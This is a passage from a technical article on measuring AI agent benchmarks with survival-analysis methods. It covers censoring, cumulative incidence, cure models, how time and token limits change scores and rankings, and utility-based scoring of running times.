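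The extra six points come from the way the method handles censoring. When a run is censored, the method divides its weight equally among the runs still going, on the assumption that it would have fared as they did. Each run starts with a weight of 10%. When the first wrong answer comes at 15 minutes, its 10% is split among the six remaining runs, which then count for 11.7% each. When the second comes at 25 minutes, its 11.7% is split among the last four, which rise to 14.6%. The correct answers at 20 and 30 minutes therefore count for 11.7% and 14.6% instead of 10% each. The assumption would be reasonable for a run lost to a server crash, which might still have succeeded, but not for a run that has already submitted a wrong answer, which has no chance of success.

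*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* reports that some researchers have interpreted such a figure as the probability of the event in an ideal world without competing events. For an agent, that would be a world in which the scaffold rejected wrong answers and sent the agent back to work. Even there, 56% would depend on a guess about how those two runs would have gone. The figure would be 50% if neither had gone on to succeed within the hour, and 70% if both had.

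### Cumulative incidence

The remedy is to follow all the endings together. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, set out the calculation in two steps for cancer researchers, whose patients may die of something else before the event under study. The first step is a Kaplan–Meier curve for endings of any kind. It gives S(tⱼ−), the share of runs still going just before time tⱼ. The second step multiplies this share by the fraction of those runs that succeed at tⱼ, and adds up the results. With cⱼ for the number of correct answers at tⱼ,

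F(t) = sum of S(tⱼ−) × cⱼ/nⱼ over all tⱼ up to t

This is the cumulative incidence, calculated with the Aalen–Johansen estimator. At 30 minutes it adds 0.4 × 1/4 = 10% to the share of correct answers, where Kaplan–Meier added 14.6%, and brings the total to 50%. Wrong answers total 20% and the other 30% of runs are still going, so the shares add up to 100%. Separate Kaplan–Meier estimates for each outcome give 56% correct and 31% wrong, which together with the unfinished runs make about 118%.

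With a single time limit and no crashes, cumulative incidence only reproduces the counts. If the server had crashed ten minutes into the run that gave a wrong answer at 25 minutes, the evaluator would know the outcomes of only nine runs. The estimator would then divide the crashed run's weight among the seven runs that were still going, giving an estimated 54% chance of success.

Evaluators can do this only if they record how each run ended. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, proposes the same method for harmful endings and reports that 79 of 102 agent-safety evaluations did not distinguish running out of budget from failure. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and sorted runs into passes, wrong answers and time-outs. They also graded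 whatever the timed-out agents had left behind, and 11.8% of those runs passed. In these runs, the agent reached the correct result at some unknown time before the limit, so the time of success is left-censored.

### The restricted mean

Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend the restricted mean for clinical trials. It is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen limit L:

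restricted mean = ∫ S(t) dt, with the integral running from 0 to L

The area under the curve up to the limit L equals the average of min(T, L), the smaller of a run's full length and the limit. For the ten runs, the curve stays at 1 for five minutes, at 0.9 for three, at 0.8 for four and so on, down to 0.3 for the last thirty. The area is 29.5 minutes, the same figure as recording unfinished runs at the limit gave. This is the average length of a run when the evaluator stops every run after an hour, but it's a poor estimate of how long the work takes. If crashes have cut some runs short, only the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve gives the average run length under the limit.

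The restricted mean always exists because min(T, L) cannot exceed L. The ordinary mean depends on the whole curve, so we can estimate it without extrapolating only if the curve reaches zero during the observed time, as *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* points out. The ten-run curve stops at 0.3, so the area beyond 60 minutes could be anything from almost zero to infinity.

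Even a few censored runs leave the mean uncertain. In *MorpheusAI*, only 4 of the 225 runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached the four-hour limit. For each additional hour those four would have taken on average, the mean rises by about a minute, while the median stays at 70 minutes.

An agent can also have a low restricted mean because it fails quickly. If it gives up on every task after one minute, its restricted mean is one minute. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, therefore separates the latency of all runs from that of successful runs, and warns that a lower figure for all runs does not show faster success if more tasks failed. One alternative is to count every run without a correct answer at the full limit. In the example, the five correct runs took 75 minutes in total and the other five count as 60 minutes each, so the average time without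 a correct answer is 37.5 minutes of the hour. The agent that gives up after one minute would score 60 minutes.

### Runs that would never end

The earlier formula S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(t), in which a share π of runs never ends, is known in statistics as a mixture cure model. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces it to papers by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. The name suits medicine, where patients who never relapse are cured, but it is misleading for agents because the "cured" runs are the ones that never end.

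Two of the ten runs submitted wrong answers and can't succeed, so the never-finishing fraction in this sample is at least 20%. If the three unfinished runs would never have succeeded either, it is 50%. A cure model is meant to narrow this range by estimating how many unfinished runs would eventually have succeeded.

The model is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that maximize the product of the contributions from all runs. A run that finished at time t contributes (1 − π) × f₀(t), where f₀ is the density corresponding to S₀. A run still going at the limit L contributes π + (1 − π) × S₀(L), because it may be stuck or just slow.

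Two models with two parameters each fit the ten runs about equally well:

| Model for the end of a run | Share that never ends | Mean time of runs that end | Log-likelihood | Expected still running after 10 hours, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with a stuck share | 27% | 19 minutes | −32.5 | 27 |
| Log-normal, every run ends | 0% | 50 minutes | −32.2 | fewer than 1 |

Data from before the 60-minute limit can't distinguish between them. An evaluator could easily tell which was closer to the truth by letting a few dozen runs continue for ten hours.

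*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for estimating π. The model's form must allow only one value of π for any given survival function, and observation must last long enough for the data to reveal that value. A fitted exponential model meets the first requirement, so it always returns an estimate of π. If observation ends too early, that estimate comes from the assumption that the tail is exponential.

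Follow-up is formally sufficient if runs can be observed for as long as the longest possible time of a run that would eventually end. No finite limit meets this condition for a heavy-tailed distribution, which has no longest time. A practical alternative is a limit by which 99% of the runs that will eventually end have done so. That limit is about 90 minutes under the exponential model and about six hours under the log-normal, so it depends on the assumption that the longer runs are supposed to test.

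A common informal check is to look for a long flat stretch at the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve and use its height as the estimate of π. In the example, the stretch runs from 30 to 60 minutes, which is only as long as the time up to the last ending. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) describes this visual check as often ambiguous and liable to overestimate the cured share, which corresponds to π here. Stopping too early inflates the estimate because it counts slow runs as stuck.

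For heavy-tailed times, *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) proposes a correction for this, using extreme value theory to adjust the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Such a correction can work as follows. Suppose 40% of runs are still going after one hour, 30% after two and 25% after four. The curve fell by 10 points in the first doubling of time and by 5 in the second. If the tail is Pareto, each further doubling brings half the previous fall, so the curve drops by 2.5 points, then 1.25, and so on, for a total of 5. It would therefore level off at 20%, not 25%. But the curve would pass through the same three points if that last 20% were very slow runs that ended after several days, in which case it would eventually fall to zero.

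The share of censored cases is hard to interpret without knowing how long those cases were observed. *Many Steps into One* (2026) used Kaplan–Meier curves to measure how long it takes to retire an agent's stored shortcuts after they go stale. Under one detection rule, the shortcuts not yet retired had been used at most 192 more times, because they went stale near the end of the data. Under some simpler rules, a few had survived 39,467 uses, which is much better evidence that a rule would never work.

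Evaluators can also raise the time limit until few runs are cut off. Buchanan and colleagues extended Terminal-Bench's limits up to 32-fold. Few runs then timed out, except with some small models, but the share of tasks solved still levelled off below 100%. For most of those agents, evaluators can therefore measure nearly all of the never-finishing fraction by counting wrong answers, which leaves little to estimate with a cure model.

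### When the reason for stopping matters

All of these estimators assume that censoring is uninformative, meaning that a run cut off at a given age has the same prospects as the runs of that age that continue. A limit fixed in advance meets this condition because it stops every run at the same point, whatever the agent is doing. Bouke requires this for estimating hazards from logs.

Fixed time limits can still bias the estimate if they differ between tasks. Terminal-Bench contributors set each task's limit based on their own use of resources. If easy tasks have a 10-minute limit and hard tasks a 100-minute limit, only hard tasks remain in a pooled Kaplan–Meier curve after 10 minutes. Pooling then amounts to assuming that the unfinished easy runs would continue like hard ones. Estimating a separate curve for each limit avoids this.

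An agent that knows its time limit may behave differently as the limit approaches, for example by submitting whatever it has. In *MorpheusAI*, the agents could check the remaining time whenever they liked. The resulting curve is correct for that limit, but as Bouke notes, we can't apply it to another limit without knowing how the agent responds to the time remaining.

The error is worse when somebody stops a run because it looks stuck. Suppose an operator had watched the ten runs and, after 22 minutes, stopped the three that were making no progress. Two other runs were still going, and they ended at 25 and 30 minutes. The Kaplan–Meier curve falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at 25 minutes and to zero at 30, which implies that every run ends within half an hour, after 19.75 minutes on average. In the original data, 30% of runs were still going after an hour. The estimate is too low because the method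 assumes that the three stopped runs would have finished about as soon as the other two, but the operator stopped them because they were making no progress.

Giving up is also informative, because agents presumably give up more often when they are making no progress. An evaluator who treats giving up as censoring assumes that those runs would have succeeded as often as the others. Giving up should count as a competing outcome, like a wrong answer. Human timings have the same problem when some people abandon a task.

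Only some infrastructure failures are informative about how a run would have gone. A login error before the agent's first step is not. Random crashes cut off more long runs than short ones, but the Kaplan–Meier method allows for that, as in the example with one-hour and ten-hour runs. A crash is informative when the run itself causes it, for example when a program fills the memory after hours of work. *Accelerate Bench* therefore scores running out of memory as the agent's failure and excludes only external faults.

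### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An evaluator can't tell from the data whether censoring was informative, because the data don't include what would have happened after a run was stopped. Independence between competing outcomes is also untestable, according to *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*. The evaluator can still work out how much the estimate depends on these assumptions about independence.

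The restricted mean up to 60 minutes would be 18.1 minutes if the three runs that the operator stopped had all ended immediately afterwards, and 29.5 minutes if they had all lasted the full hour. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 19.75 minutes is near the bottom of this range, but the true value is probably near the top because the operator chose runs that looked stuck.

The bounds on an agent's success rate are wide when many runs are lost. Buchanan and colleagues filtered out about 27% of the original Terminal-Bench runs because of infrastructure errors. If an agent passed 60% of the other 73%, its success rate over all runs would be 44% if every lost run had failed and 71% if every one had passed. Counting crashes as failures, as in *SpatialBench*, gives the lower bound. Reporting 60% assumes that the lost runs would have passed at the same rate as the rest.

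A sensitivity analysis replaces the extremes with a range that the evaluator can defend. If the lost runs would have passed between half as often and just as often as the others, the result lies between 52% and 60%. The evaluator could check this assumption by reading a sample of the logs to see whether the runs were lost before the agent had started or hours into the work. Restarting a random sample of the lost runs, with enough protection that they all finish, would be a better check.

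### An experiment with premature claims

Survival methods also apply to events other than finishing a task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test for agents. At each of 20 steps, the agent could claim one point and end the episode, or wait. Waiting to the end earned two points. The event is the claim, and an agent that never claimed is censored at step 20. The limit was fixed in advance and was the same for every agent, so the censoring is uninformative.

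They varied four things: whether the agent saw what others chose, the age in its assigned persona, how much the persona craved sweets, and whether the agent was required or only allowed to question itself before deciding. These combined into 64 conditions. They collected 84,540 episodes from eight earlier-generation language models. About 6.2% of agents claimed at the very start, and 82.4% waited to the end. The restricted mean was 16.5 steps. The reported claim rate is 17.6%, but the 14,025 claims counted are 16.6% of the episodes. Averaging over conditions with unequal numbers of episodes could explain the gap.

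They also report a median time to claim of 17 steps. This can't be the median of the Kaplan–Meier curve, which is the time at which the curve falls to one half. Because 82% of agents never claimed, the pooled curve stays far above one half for all 20 steps, so its median is either beyond 20 steps or doesn't exist.

Models with similar totals can differ in timing, and the models' hazard curves had three broad shapes. The hazard was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. It was concentrated in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked early and rose again near the end.

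To measure the effect of each condition, they fitted a discrete-time hazard model. Each episode supplies one row of data per step until the agent claims or the episode ends. A logistic regression then estimates h(t), the probability of a claim at step t by an agent that has waited so far:

log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = αₜ + Xβ

The terms αₜ let the baseline risk vary freely from step to step. X records the conditions, and each condition multiplies the odds of claiming at each step by its exp(β).

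| Comparison | Odds ratio, eight models |
|---|---|
| Child persona, against adult | 8.65 |
| Senior persona, against adult | 5.60 |
| Neutral about sweets, against craving them | 0.26 |
| Self-questioning required, against optional | 1.10 |
| Alone, against seeing others' choices | 0.99 |

Because these factors apply at every step, their effects accumulate. If adult personas had a constant 1% chance of claiming at each step, 18% would claim within 20 steps. Multiplying the odds by 8.65 would raise the chance per step to 8%, and 81% would claim within 20 steps.

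The last comparison in the table shows no detectable effect of seeing others (p = 0.51), but this could easily mislead because a pooled odds ratio averages over models that may respond differently. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, had found an effect across 19,200 episodes with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. In that study, isolation cut the odds of claiming at each step by 22%, and required self-questioning raised them by 42%, compared with 10% in the larger study. A pooled odds ratio therefore needs to be checked against each model separately.

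## How the time limit changes the score

A benchmark score is the share of runs that produce a correct answer before the time limit L. This share is F(L), the value of the cumulative incidence curve at L. In the ten-run example, the agent scores 20% with a 10-minute limit, 40% with a 20-minute limit and 50% with any limit between 30 minutes and an hour. Many evaluators publish only one point on the curve.

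### When the limit decides the ranking

Suppose that agent A can solve 60% of a set of tasks and works quickly, while agent B can solve 90% but works slowly. Their successful runs have exponential running times, with a mean of 10 minutes for A and 60 minutes for B. All other runs go on forever, and neither agent ever submits a wrong answer. Then

F_A(t) = 0.6 × (1 − exp(−t/10))

F_B(t) = 0.9 × (1 − exp(−t/60))

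| Time limit | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 38% | 14% |
| 30 minutes | 57% | 35% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 57% |
| 2 hours | 60% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 60% | 88% |

The curves cross at 66 minutes. A looks far better with a half-hour limit, and B does with a two-hour limit. The ranking also depends on how fast each model's provider runs it. If B's provider ran it twice as fast, the same model would score 78% within an hour and beat A.

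On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR published in 2024, agents outscored human experts when both had little time, and the experts moved ahead when both had longer. METR later included RE-Bench in its time-horizon measurements, where the time given to people helps define success for agents. According to Kwa and colleagues, people had eight hours and were told to score as high as they could. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. If people had been limited to four hours, the threshold would presumably have been lower and more agents would have passed.

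Buchanan and colleagues found a similar change in ranking on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, when they compared GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 at a range of budgets. GLM 5.1 solved most of its tasks with much less time and far fewer tokens, but GPT 5.4 solved more tasks on version 2.0 at the largest budget. After the maintainers repaired faulty tasks for version 2.1, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks than before and led at the largest budget too.

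### What happens when time runs out

Evaluations differ in how they score runs that are unfinished at the limit. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), a run on SWE-bench Verified fails if it needs more than 250 steps. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), each run has 50 minutes, and the evaluators test whatever repair exists at the deadline. *TML-Bench* (2026), which uses data-science competitions, allows 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds and counts a late run as a timeout even if it has already produced a submission.

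How unfinished runs are scored matters little when few runs reach the time limit. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 3.8% of runs reached a five-hour limit. The evaluators graded the work those runs left behind, which averaged 20.7 points out of 100, against 33.2 for the other runs. Giving the unfinished runs zero would lower the overall average by 0.8 points. If they had scored as well as the others, the average would be half a point higher. An agent that saves a usable version early loses little at the deadline, so the effect can vary across agents. Unfinished runs scored almost as well as finished ones under OpenAI's Codex scaffold (35.1 against 36.8) but scored nothing under a scaffold called Terminus.

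The score also depends on whether the agent knows about the limit. SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, has an official low-budget tier that allows 50 model calls and $2 per run. According to *Scrouting* (2026), no prompt in the official scaffold mentions this budget, and the scaffold submits the agent's current work when the budget runs out. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested the effect of showing the agent its remaining budget, using all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and a limit of 50 tool calls. Gemini 3 Flash solved 55.4% when it could see how many calls it had left, 18.6 percentage points more than when it could not.

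### How much longer limits add

Terminal-Bench's original time limits were tight enough to distort comparisons between scaffolds. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of all failed runs on version 2.1 had timed out. The share ranged from 18% under Google's Gemini CLI to 68% under Claude Code, though the models differed between scaffolds. The Codex scaffold helped mainly by making models faster. GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher under Codex than under Terminus-2, a simpler scaffold, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers extended the limits 32-fold. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

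A few tasks can account for most of the effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2, and scores rose by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits but that agents solved reliably without them. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so five of them going from never solved to always solved would add 5.6 points. The study names five of the tasks behind the gain, one of which requires a version of the game Doom for an unusual processor. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests of version 2.1, agents passed that task in only 1.7% of runs at the standard limit. The repairs for that version had guaranteed only that the reference solution and its tests could run with some room to spare, but an agent also needs time to find a solution.

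Spending limits can have larger effects. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), agents write or update software tests with a budget of $3 per task. The paper also calculates each agent's score under a $1 budget by counting every run that cost more than $1 as a failure.

| Scaffold with Claude Opus 4.7 | Writing tests: $3 | Writing tests: $1 | Updating tests: $3 | Updating tests: $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70.6% | 44.2% | 86.1% | 54.8% |
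| SWE-Agent | 59.5% | 18.8% | 73.2% | 18.1% |

On writing tests, the gap between the two scaffolds grows from 11 points to 25. Agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro lose less. This calculation gives the score under a $1 limit that the agent doesn't know about. An agent that could see its remaining budget might economise and score higher.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the widest comparison, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, ten times per task, with far more tokens than usual. The table gives the gain in score from the usual token budget to the largest, averaged across the six models. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

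| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

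The gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because the budgets rose only 1.4-fold and 1.9-fold. Published budgets start at about 0.9 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and an evaluator who starts there has much more to gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on these two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, a 600-fold increase hardly helped. The mathematics result is based on only 12 problems, so each problem is worth 8 points, and the gain varied greatly between models.

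McFadyen and colleagues let each agent submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs they told it whether each answer was right. Their curves count a run as successful from its first correct answer, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks. The curves are therefore most relevant when answers can be checked, for example by a test suite.

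A flat curve doesn't prove that the agent has reached its limit either. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs in the feedback comparison ended because a second model flagged the agent as repeating itself. More tokens couldn't have helped those runs once they were stopped, but a different scaffold might have put the extra tokens to use.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew. A small fixed budget can therefore hide some of the difference between generations. The budget also matters on RE-Bench, where people overtook the 2024 agents by making better use of additional hours.

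### Hardware and server speed

When the time limit is set in minutes, the score depends partly on the speed of the servers and network. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found in its Terminal-Bench logs that agents lost time to slow replies from the model's provider, repeated requests, and software downloads that shared a network connection with other runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the servers were busier at some hours, though Anthropic hadn't measured this formally.

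Anthropic measured the effect of hardware limits by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processors to no cap. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement. Up to three times the recommended resources, the main effect of raising the limit was to prevent crashes, and the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points, because agents could use methods that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard libraries and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed very little memory.

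On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. Developers don't always use a benchmark's own time limits. In *Motif 3*, a technical report on a new model, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave every Terminal-Bench 2.1 task at least two hours. Comparing their score with one obtained under the standard limits would favour their model.

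For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers switched to Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with generous resources, then chose a setting that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. This removes most of the effect of speed on the score, but models still differ in how many tokens they use. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, over three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and sometimes reached the time limit.

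### METR's check on its own limits

METR now makes six runs per task, each with a token limit and a time limit, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR allowed 32 million tokens per run, its highest limit until then, because the model's interface made the scaffold use more tokens per action. It then calculated the time horizon the model would have had with each smaller budget, counting every run that had not finished within that budget as a failure. The horizon rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. METR concluded that this model and the others it compared were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets.

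Some of the curves jump at the end because the scaffold reminds the agent to submit its work when it has nearly run out of tokens. With a smaller budget the reminder would come sooner, so the curve understates the score the agent could get with that budget. The jump isn't evidence that scores would keep rising beyond 32 million tokens.

AISI found a much larger effect on its cybersecurity tasks. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% time horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year's releases was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task grew with the task's human time as a power law, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. If tokens were the only obstacle, a 20-fold increase should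 extend the horizon at least 20-fold. It rose about sevenfold, so ability must have limited the agents too.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

An evaluator with a fixed amount of running time can shorten the time limit and make more runs. Suppose the evaluator has 100 hours for agent B from the example. With a one-hour limit, an average run takes 40 minutes, which allows 150 runs. With a four-hour limit, an average run takes 77 minutes, which allows 78 runs. The standard error is about 4 points either way, because the shorter limit gives more runs but also a success rate closer to 50%, where rates are hardest to estimate precisely. However, the score is 57% with the one-hour limit and 88% with the four-hour limit, and more runs can't correct that difference.

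For agent A, the longer limit would raise the average run from 30 minutes to 102 and add almost nothing to the score, since the runs still going after an hour will never end. The evaluator can't know this in advance but can test it on a sample. Suppose 100 runs by A with a one-hour limit leave 40 unfinished. The evaluator picks 15 of these at random and lets them continue for three more hours, which takes 45 hours instead of the 120 needed to continue all 40. If none of the 15 succeeds, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 18% of the unfinished runs would have succeeded, which would put the four-hour score at most 7 points above the one-hour score. With agent B, about 11 of the 15 would succeed, showing that one hour was too short.

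Repeated runs are necessary even with a generous limit. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. A score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they used, with a standard deviation of over 1.5 points. Averaging four independent runs per problem would halve the standard deviation. The 0.3-point gain that McFadyen and colleagues found from doubling the SWE-Bench Pro budget is far too small to detect with one run per problem.

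### Reporting the whole curve

One set of long runs is enough to draw the curve. The evaluator runs every task to the largest affordable limit and records when each correct answer arrived. With N runs, the curve at time t is

F(t) = (number of runs with a correct answer by time t) / N

McFadyen and colleagues use this formula with tokens in place of minutes. If crashes cut some runs short, the evaluator needs the cumulative incidence estimator instead. A logarithmic time axis makes both quick and late successes easier to see. Resampling whole tasks gives a better margin of error than resampling single runs, since runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

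Agents may work differently under a shorter limit, so the evaluator should check the part of the curve for short limits against a few runs in which the agent knows its limit is short. The publication should also state the unit of the limit, the hardware, how the evaluators graded unfinished work and whether the agent could see its remaining budget.

McFadyen and colleagues summarise whether a curve is still rising with its recent slope, in points per tenfold increase in budget:

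g = (F(L) − F(L/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They treat less than 1 point as weak growth. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were above this threshold at 10 million tokens. The slope can mislead because it describes the last doubling, not the next one. At four hours, agent B has a slope of 35 points per tenfold increase, but its curve can rise by less than 2 more points before reaching its 90% ceiling. With a heavy tail, a much lower slope could persist through many further increases in the limit. The slope can show that the limit still matters, but it can't predict the final score.

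### Single numbers that combine success and speed

People choosing between agents often want one number for both success and speed. The simplest is the time spent per solved task. The ten runs took 295 minutes and solved five tasks, or 59 minutes per solved task. This figure also depends on the time limit. With a 12-minute limit, the same agent would spend 109 minutes and solve three tasks, so the figure would be 36 minutes. An agent can also score better by giving up early. One that stops every run after a minute and solves only one easy task in ten spends 10 minutes per solved task, so it looks six times as good as the agent that solves five.

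The penalised average deals with this by counting each failure as c times the limit. It is common in contests for combinatorial solvers. For the ten runs, the successful ones took 75 minutes in total, and each of the five failures counts as 60 × c minutes:

penalised average = (75 + 5 × 60c) / 10 = 7.5 + 30c

This gives 67.5 minutes if a failure counts double and 307.5 minutes if it counts tenfold. Failures make up 89% of the first score and 98% of the second, so the speed of the successful runs has little effect on either score.

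The penalty factor c can also change which agent wins. Suppose a second agent solves six of the ten tasks but takes 50 minutes on each. Its penalised average is 30 + 24c minutes, which is 78 at c = 2 and 270 at c = 10. It loses to the first agent when c is below 3.75 and wins when c is above 3.75.

A longer limit can lower the average. With a 29-minute limit, the ten-run agent solves four tasks and scores 39.3 minutes at a factor of 2. With a 30-minute limit, it solves five tasks and scores 37.5 minutes.

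### Scoring by what an answer is worth

*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) derives a score from what the user wants. In its example, two algorithms are each run on 100 problems. The first solves 99 of them in one second each but hasn't solved the last after ten days. The second has worked on every problem for ten days and solved none. Nearly everyone would choose the first, but the average running time can't justify that choice, because the first algorithm might take a century to solve its last problem.

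The theory covers algorithms that either return a correct answer or keep running. The user stops a run at some time cap κ, which may be uncertain. The theory makes six assumptions about the user's preferences.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | A user who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. |
| Monotonicity | When chance decides which of two algorithms runs, a higher chance of the better one is better. |
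| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some random mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. |
| Independence | Replacing each possible outcome with an equally good gamble doesn't change the value of the whole. |
| Eagerness | An algorithm that always takes time t is at least as good as one that never takes less. |
| Relevance | Solving the problem before the cap is strictly better than not solving it. |

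The first four closely follow the axioms that economists use to derive expected utility. The last two are specific to running times.

Take a run that solves the problem after time t, when the cap is κ. Compare it with a gamble that solves the problem instantly with probability p and never solves it otherwise. By continuity, some value of p makes the two equally good, and this value is the run's utility, p(t, κ). It is 1 at time zero, never rises with t, stays positive until the cap and is 0 from then on. By independence, the user can replace every possible run of an algorithm with its equivalent gamble. The algorithm as a whole is then worth the same as a single gamble with a winning probability of

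score = E[p(t, κ)]

where the average covers both the running time and the cap. By monotonicity, the user prefers the algorithm with the higher score. Any other valid scoring function is a rescaled version of this one. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the score exists even if the mean running time is infinite.

The form of p depends first on how the answer's value changes with time. If an answer is worth the same at any moment before a known cap, the score is the share of problems solved, F(κ). If a solution is worth v dollars and running time costs α dollars per minute, then

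p(t, κ) = (v + α(κ − t)) / (v + ακ) for t < κ

Under this formula, a penalised average that counts each failure as c times the limit ranks algorithms in the same way as setting v = (c − 1) × ακ. With a one-hour limit, a factor of 2 means that a solution is worth one hour of running time, and a factor of 10 means that it is worth nine hours. The two agents with 67.5 and 78 minutes are equally good if a solution is worth 2.75 hours of running time. A user who knows what running time costs and what a solution is worth can calculate the factor instead of guessing it.

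When c = 1, v is zero. Graham and colleagues therefore object that ranking algorithms by their capped average (the restricted mean) implies that solving the problem has no value.

Uncertainty about the cap also makes utility fall with time. If an answer keeps its full value until a deadline the user doesn't know, its utility at time t is the probability that the deadline hasn't passed. Graham and colleagues recommend the maximum-entropy distribution of deadlines, which assumes as little as possible beyond what the user knows. If the user knows only the latest possible deadline κ₀, the distribution is uniform and the utility is 1 − t/κ₀. If the user knows only the average deadline κ₀, the utility is exp(−t/κ₀). If the user knows only that the deadline will exceed κ₀, and roughly by what factor, the utility is 1 up to κ₀ and (κ₀/t)^α after that.

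The uniform case gives a better reason to rank algorithms by the restricted mean. If a user values the solution but their deadline is equally likely to fall at any time up to κ₀, a run that takes time t scores 1 − t/κ₀, or 0 if it passes κ₀. Averaging these scores over all runs ranks algorithms exactly as the restricted mean does.

The exponential utility is easy to apply to agents A and B. Let the average deadline be m minutes. A successful run by A, with a mean of 10 minutes, finishes before the deadline with probability m/(m + 10), and one by B with probability m/(m + 60). The scores are

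A: 0.6 × m/(m + 10)

B: 0.9 × m/(m + 60)

With an average deadline of one hour, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.45. Their scores are equal at an average of 90 minutes, and B scores higher beyond that. With a fixed limit, B overtakes A at 66 minutes. B needs a longer average deadline to overtake A when deadlines vary because some come early, and those favour A, the faster agent.

Graham and colleagues also tested how much the choice of utility function matters in practice. They evaluated 972 configurations of a solver on 20,118 logic problems and picked the best configuration under each of four utility functions. A configuration picked under one function sometimes achieved only 63% of the available utility under another. When they rescored one track of a 2021 solver competition, every utility function they tried produced a different top three.

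### How many runs the score needs

A user can estimate this score from capped runs without knowing anything about the tail. To be within ε of the true score with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to make

m = (ln(2/δ) / 2) × ((2 − ε)/ε)²

runs and stop each one when its utility has fallen to ε/2. Anything that happens after the cap can change the score by at most ε/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average of bounded quantities, covers the remaining error.

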